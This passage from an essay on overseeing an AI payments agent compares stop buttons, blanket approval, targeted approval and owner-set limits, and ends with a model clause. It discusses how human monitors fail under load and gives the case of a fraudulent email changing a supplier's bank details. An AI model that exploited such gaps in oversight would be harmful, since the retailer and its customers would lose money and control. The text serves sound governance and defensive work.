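A change of bank details belongs with the large transfers because later payments go to the new account, even though the change itself moves no money. These 50 actions make up 0.25% of the agent's work and about 75% of the expected loss.

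### A power to stop the agent

Under a rule modelled on Article 14 of the EU AI Act, an employee would monitor the agent and be able to stop it. The agent acts every 4.3 seconds on average, day and night, so the employee can't check whether each payment goes to the right person. Nearly all of the 20 wrong actions would take effect. The employee might notice a sudden burst of refunds but could still stop the agent too late.

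In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost over $460 million, according to the US securities regulator (SEC, 2013). Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails about the error to a group of staff. The firm had not designed the emails as alerts and did not act on them that day. A rule that requires a stop button should therefore also require that warnings go to a specific person who must respond.

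### Approval of every action

If each approval takes three minutes, approving all 20,000 actions takes 1,000 hours a day, or 125 people working eight hours each without a break. At £20 an hour, they would cost £20,000 a day, more than the £13,420 they would save if they caught every error.

They wouldn't catch every error. The number they miss is

undetected errors = *N* × *p* × (1 − *c*),

where *N* is the number of actions reviewed, *p* the error rate and *c* the share of errors that reviewers catch. Errors in actions that nobody reviews come on top of this. Here *N* is 20,000 and *p* is 0.001, so reviewers who caught 90% of errors would miss 2 a day. If they did no better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who caught about 14% of dangerous commands, they would miss about 17.

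A heavy workload can lower *c*. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who catches every dangerous action in the first 50 reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. When the simulated system sent this reviewer 72% of its actions, 22% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 39% when it sent all of them. Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue rather than measuring it in people, so the result shows only that extra review can do harm if reviewers tire in roughly this way. On the same assumptions, the retailer's 125 reviewers, with 160 actions each, would catch about 55% of errors.

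Software can also make it easy to approve an action without reading the warnings. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup Global Markets entered a $444 billion basket of shares instead of a $58 million one. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) records that the system put 711 alerts in one pop-up window, which showed only 18 lines at a time. The trader could not override 65 of them but overrode the rest. The system did not require anyone to scroll through the alerts first. The firm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order.

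### Approval of high-consequence actions only

Reviewing the 50 large transfers and changes of bank details at 15 minutes each takes 12.5 hours a day, which requires two people and costs about £250. If the reviewers catch 90% of the errors in these actions, they miss one about every 200 days. Nobody reviews the other 19,950 actions, so about 20 errors a day still get through, nearly all of them in refunds.

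Counting errors makes this rule look useless, but counting money does not. The average loss falls to £4,420 a day: £1,000 from the large actions, £1,900 from supplier payments and £1,520 from refunds. Approving everything does better only if the reviewers catch more than 67% of all errors:

| Share caught when people approve everything | Errors missed a day | Average loss a day |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | £1,342 |
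| 67% | 6.6 | £4,429 |
| 55% | 9 | £6,039 |
| 14% | 17.2 | £11,541 |

These losses leave out reviewers' wages. With wages included, having reviewers approve every payment would be more expensive for this retailer at any detection rate. If the agent made ten times as many errors, that rule would be cheaper once reviewers caught more than about 82% of them.

Most companies will have a fixed number of reviewers, so each additional request takes time from the others. The retailer's two reviewers have a total of 960 minutes a day, or 19 minutes for each of the 50 actions. If the retailer also sent them the 950 supplier payments, they would have 58 seconds for each action. If their detection rate then fell from 90% to 50%, they would catch about 11 times as many errors but prevent only £5,950 of losses a day instead of £9,000, because they would miss more of the large errors. Adding the supplier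 payments prevents more losses only if the two reviewers still catch at least 76% of errors.

In general, more review helps only while *c* times the expected loss in the reviewed actions keeps rising. The retailer can estimate *c* by planting errors.

### A named owner with authorised limits

Under the last rule, the head of payments sets the agent's limits and answers for every action within them, but doesn't approve actions individually. For example, she might allow refunds of up to £200, and only to the account the customer paid from. This rule removes the incentive to approve thousands of requests without reading them, and gives an aggrieved customer someone to hold responsible.

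It may do little about ordinary mistakes. An £80 refund for goods the customer never returned complies with both limits. So does a £200,000 transfer to the wrong listed supplier, if the limits allow transfers of that size.

In *The Mills Review*, a study for the FCA, Mills (2026) calls someone in the head of payments' position an "observer". He thinks that when a human only observes, accountability under the senior managers regime remains clear but becomes harder to exercise, and meaningful human control is likely to be hard to demonstrate. The head of payments therefore needs regular information about what the agent does within her limits.

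| Rule | Hours of approval a day | Errors that take effect | Average loss a day | Who answers for a wrong refund? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to stop | None | About 20 | About £13,420 | The retailer, with nobody named |
| Approval of everything, 55% caught | 1,000 | About 9 | About £6,040 | The approver, for how well they checked it |
| Approval of 50 actions, 90% caught | 12.5 | About 20 | About £4,420 | The retailer, with nobody named |
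| Owner and limits | None | Up to 20 | Up to £13,420 | The head of payments |

### Why the refunds need a cumulative cap

The refunds average £80 but total £1.52 million a day. A limit of £200 per refund would allow 19,000 refunds to cost £3.8 million a day, and would not limit how many the agent makes.

Citigroup had this problem with the mistaken basket. It blocked any single stock above $2 billion but had no such limit on the basket's total value, although its New York desk had one. Knight's controls also could not stop orders that took the whole firm above its financial thresholds.

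Payment law already combines the two kinds of limit. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets a bank skip the usual security check on an online payment of up to €30 if previous payments since the last check total no more than €100 or number no more than five. The British figures in the FCA's *Article 16 Low-value transactions* (2021) are £25, £85 and five. Because the conditions are joined by "or", a bank that relies on the count can let through five payments of €30, which total €150, so a drafter who wants to limit both the total and the count should write "and".

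The period a cap covers also matters. Suppose the retailer caps refunds at £1.7 million a day, and a fault makes the agent send every refund twice. If refunds are spread evenly, the agent reaches the cap after more than 13 hours, when £850,000 has gone out in duplicates. A cap of £120,000 an hour, about twice the normal rate, stops it after 57 minutes, when £60,000 has gone out in duplicates. Limiting total refunds on each order to its price would block the first duplicate of any full refund, so a cap works best as a backup to limits on each order.

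Someone other than the agent has to enforce these limits. Open Banking's *VRP Payments with SCA exemption* (2026), a UK standard for recurring payments of varying amounts, gives this job to the customer's bank. The customer agrees to a fixed payee, a maximum per payment, a maximum per period, and either an expiry date or ongoing consent. The bank must reject any payment outside those terms, so a fault in the software that requests the payments can't raise the limit.

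### A model clause

The retailer can combine approval for the few large actions with limits for the rest:

1. The company shall name an owner for the agent, and a deputy who takes over in the owner's absence. The owner sets the limits in paragraph 2, can stop the agent at any time, and must explain any payment within those limits to the regulator and to anyone it harms.
2. Without approval, the agent may pay only a listed supplier account or the account a customer paid from. The owner shall set maximum amounts per payment, per order, per hour and per day. Software that the agent cannot alter shall block any payment above them. When the agent reaches an hourly or daily maximum, it may not pay again until the owner restarts it and records why.
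3. A named approver must consent before the agent adds or changes a listed account, or makes a payment that takes a recipient's total for the day above £50,000. The approver must not benefit from the action. Consent covers one exact action, works once, and lapses after 15 minutes or if any detail changes.
4. An approver's silence is never consent. The company shall name a second approver and set the number of requests each may handle in a day. Any further requests shall wait.
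5. The owner shall have someone check a random sample of unapproved payments each day. The company shall record who approved each action and who owned the limits at the time.

The £50,000 threshold is more predictable than a word like "risky". Turan had an AI model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label 125 actions by coding agents. The cautious reviewer called 45 of them safe and the pragmatic one 87. Real approvers could easily disagree too. Adding up each recipient's payments also prevents the agent from avoiding the threshold by splitting a £200,000 transfer into five payments of £40,000.

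The requirement that approvers not benefit from the payments they approve follows *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), which warns that an overseer who gains from an approval has a reason not to intervene. For example, a buyer whose bonus depends on fast deliveries should not approve payments to the supplier. The daily maximum comes from *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which recommends slowing the work, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers when there are more requests than people can handle. The retailer's two approvers can handle 64 requests in 16 hours, so on a day with 70 requests, six would wait until the next day or go to an extra approver.

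The restart rule has a precedent in finance. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which also remains in UK law, requires a trading system to switch off after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated staff member re-enables it. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order.

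The clause governs the retailer, but the retailer's bank must still follow payment law. Mills says that law assumes human approval and does not fit payments by autonomous agents. The UK government opened a consultation on payment services regulation in July 2026. The EU regulation already lets banks skip the usual security check for dedicated corporate payment processes if the authorities are satisfied that those processes are at least as secure.

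### A changed recipient

At 10:00 an approver consents to a £120,000 payment to a packaging supplier. At 10:05 the agent reads an email, apparently from the supplier, with new bank details. The approval lapses because the account is different, and the agent needs separate consent to change the listed account. EU payment law similarly invalidates the authentication code for a single payment if the amount or payee changes.

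For a batch, the EU rule ties the code to the total amount and the specified payees. Read literally, this would let £20,000 move from one supplier in the batch to another without a new approval. The model clause prevents this by requiring each approval to cover one exact action.

If the email is fraudulent and the approver accepts the new account without phoning the supplier, the approver answers for skipping that check. If the approver phones a number given in the email because the company supplied no other, the manager who designed the check should answer too. If the software sends the money to the new account without a fresh approval, the owner answers and may demand an explanation from whoever built the software. In each case, the retailer pays any compensation it owes under other law.

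### An absent approver

On Friday afternoon the agent needs approval for a £200,000 payment, but the approver is on leave. The request goes to the second approver. If that person doesn't respond either, the payment isn't made. *Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture on agent software, recommends that a blocked action give staff the reason, the current facts and a proposed next step. The second approver could then decide on Monday without reconstructing the case.

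A named substitute needs to know what to do. During Citigroup's error, the team that normally monitored such trades was on leave, and the team covering for it did not react to 284 alerts.

The absent approver should not have to answer for the delay. The second approver answers for ignoring a request they received and had time to handle. If the retailer never named a second approver, or named one who was also on leave, whoever was responsible for arranging cover answers for the late payment.

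Some late payments do serious harm, for instance when they leave a supplier unable to pay its staff. The retailer could add an emergency procedure like the one in the EU trading rules. Those rules let a firm submit a blocked order only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances. The firm's risk managers must verify it and a designated individual must authorise it.

### A repeated small error

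Suppose an update makes the agent add £2 to every refund. The error costs £38,000 a day, nearly three times as much as all the agent's ordinary errors. Each refund is still far below £200, and the day's total of £1.558 million is below the £1.7 million cap. If a customer returns only part of an order, the extra £2 may not take the refund above the order's price either. The two approvers never see a refund, so they can't notice the mistake.

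The daily sample can reveal the error. Checking 100 refunds at three minutes each takes five hours, and since the error affects every refund, a competent checker should find it on the first day. If it affected only 1% of refunds, a sample of 100 would have about a 63% chance of including at least one affected refund, and three days of samples would have about a 95% chance.

The owner answers for this error because the refunds were within her limits. She has to explain why the limits allowed it, when the sample revealed it and what she did next. The developer may have to answer for a faulty update. But if the owner asked for five hours of checking a day and her manager refused to pay for it, the manager should answer for leaving her without the means to find the error.
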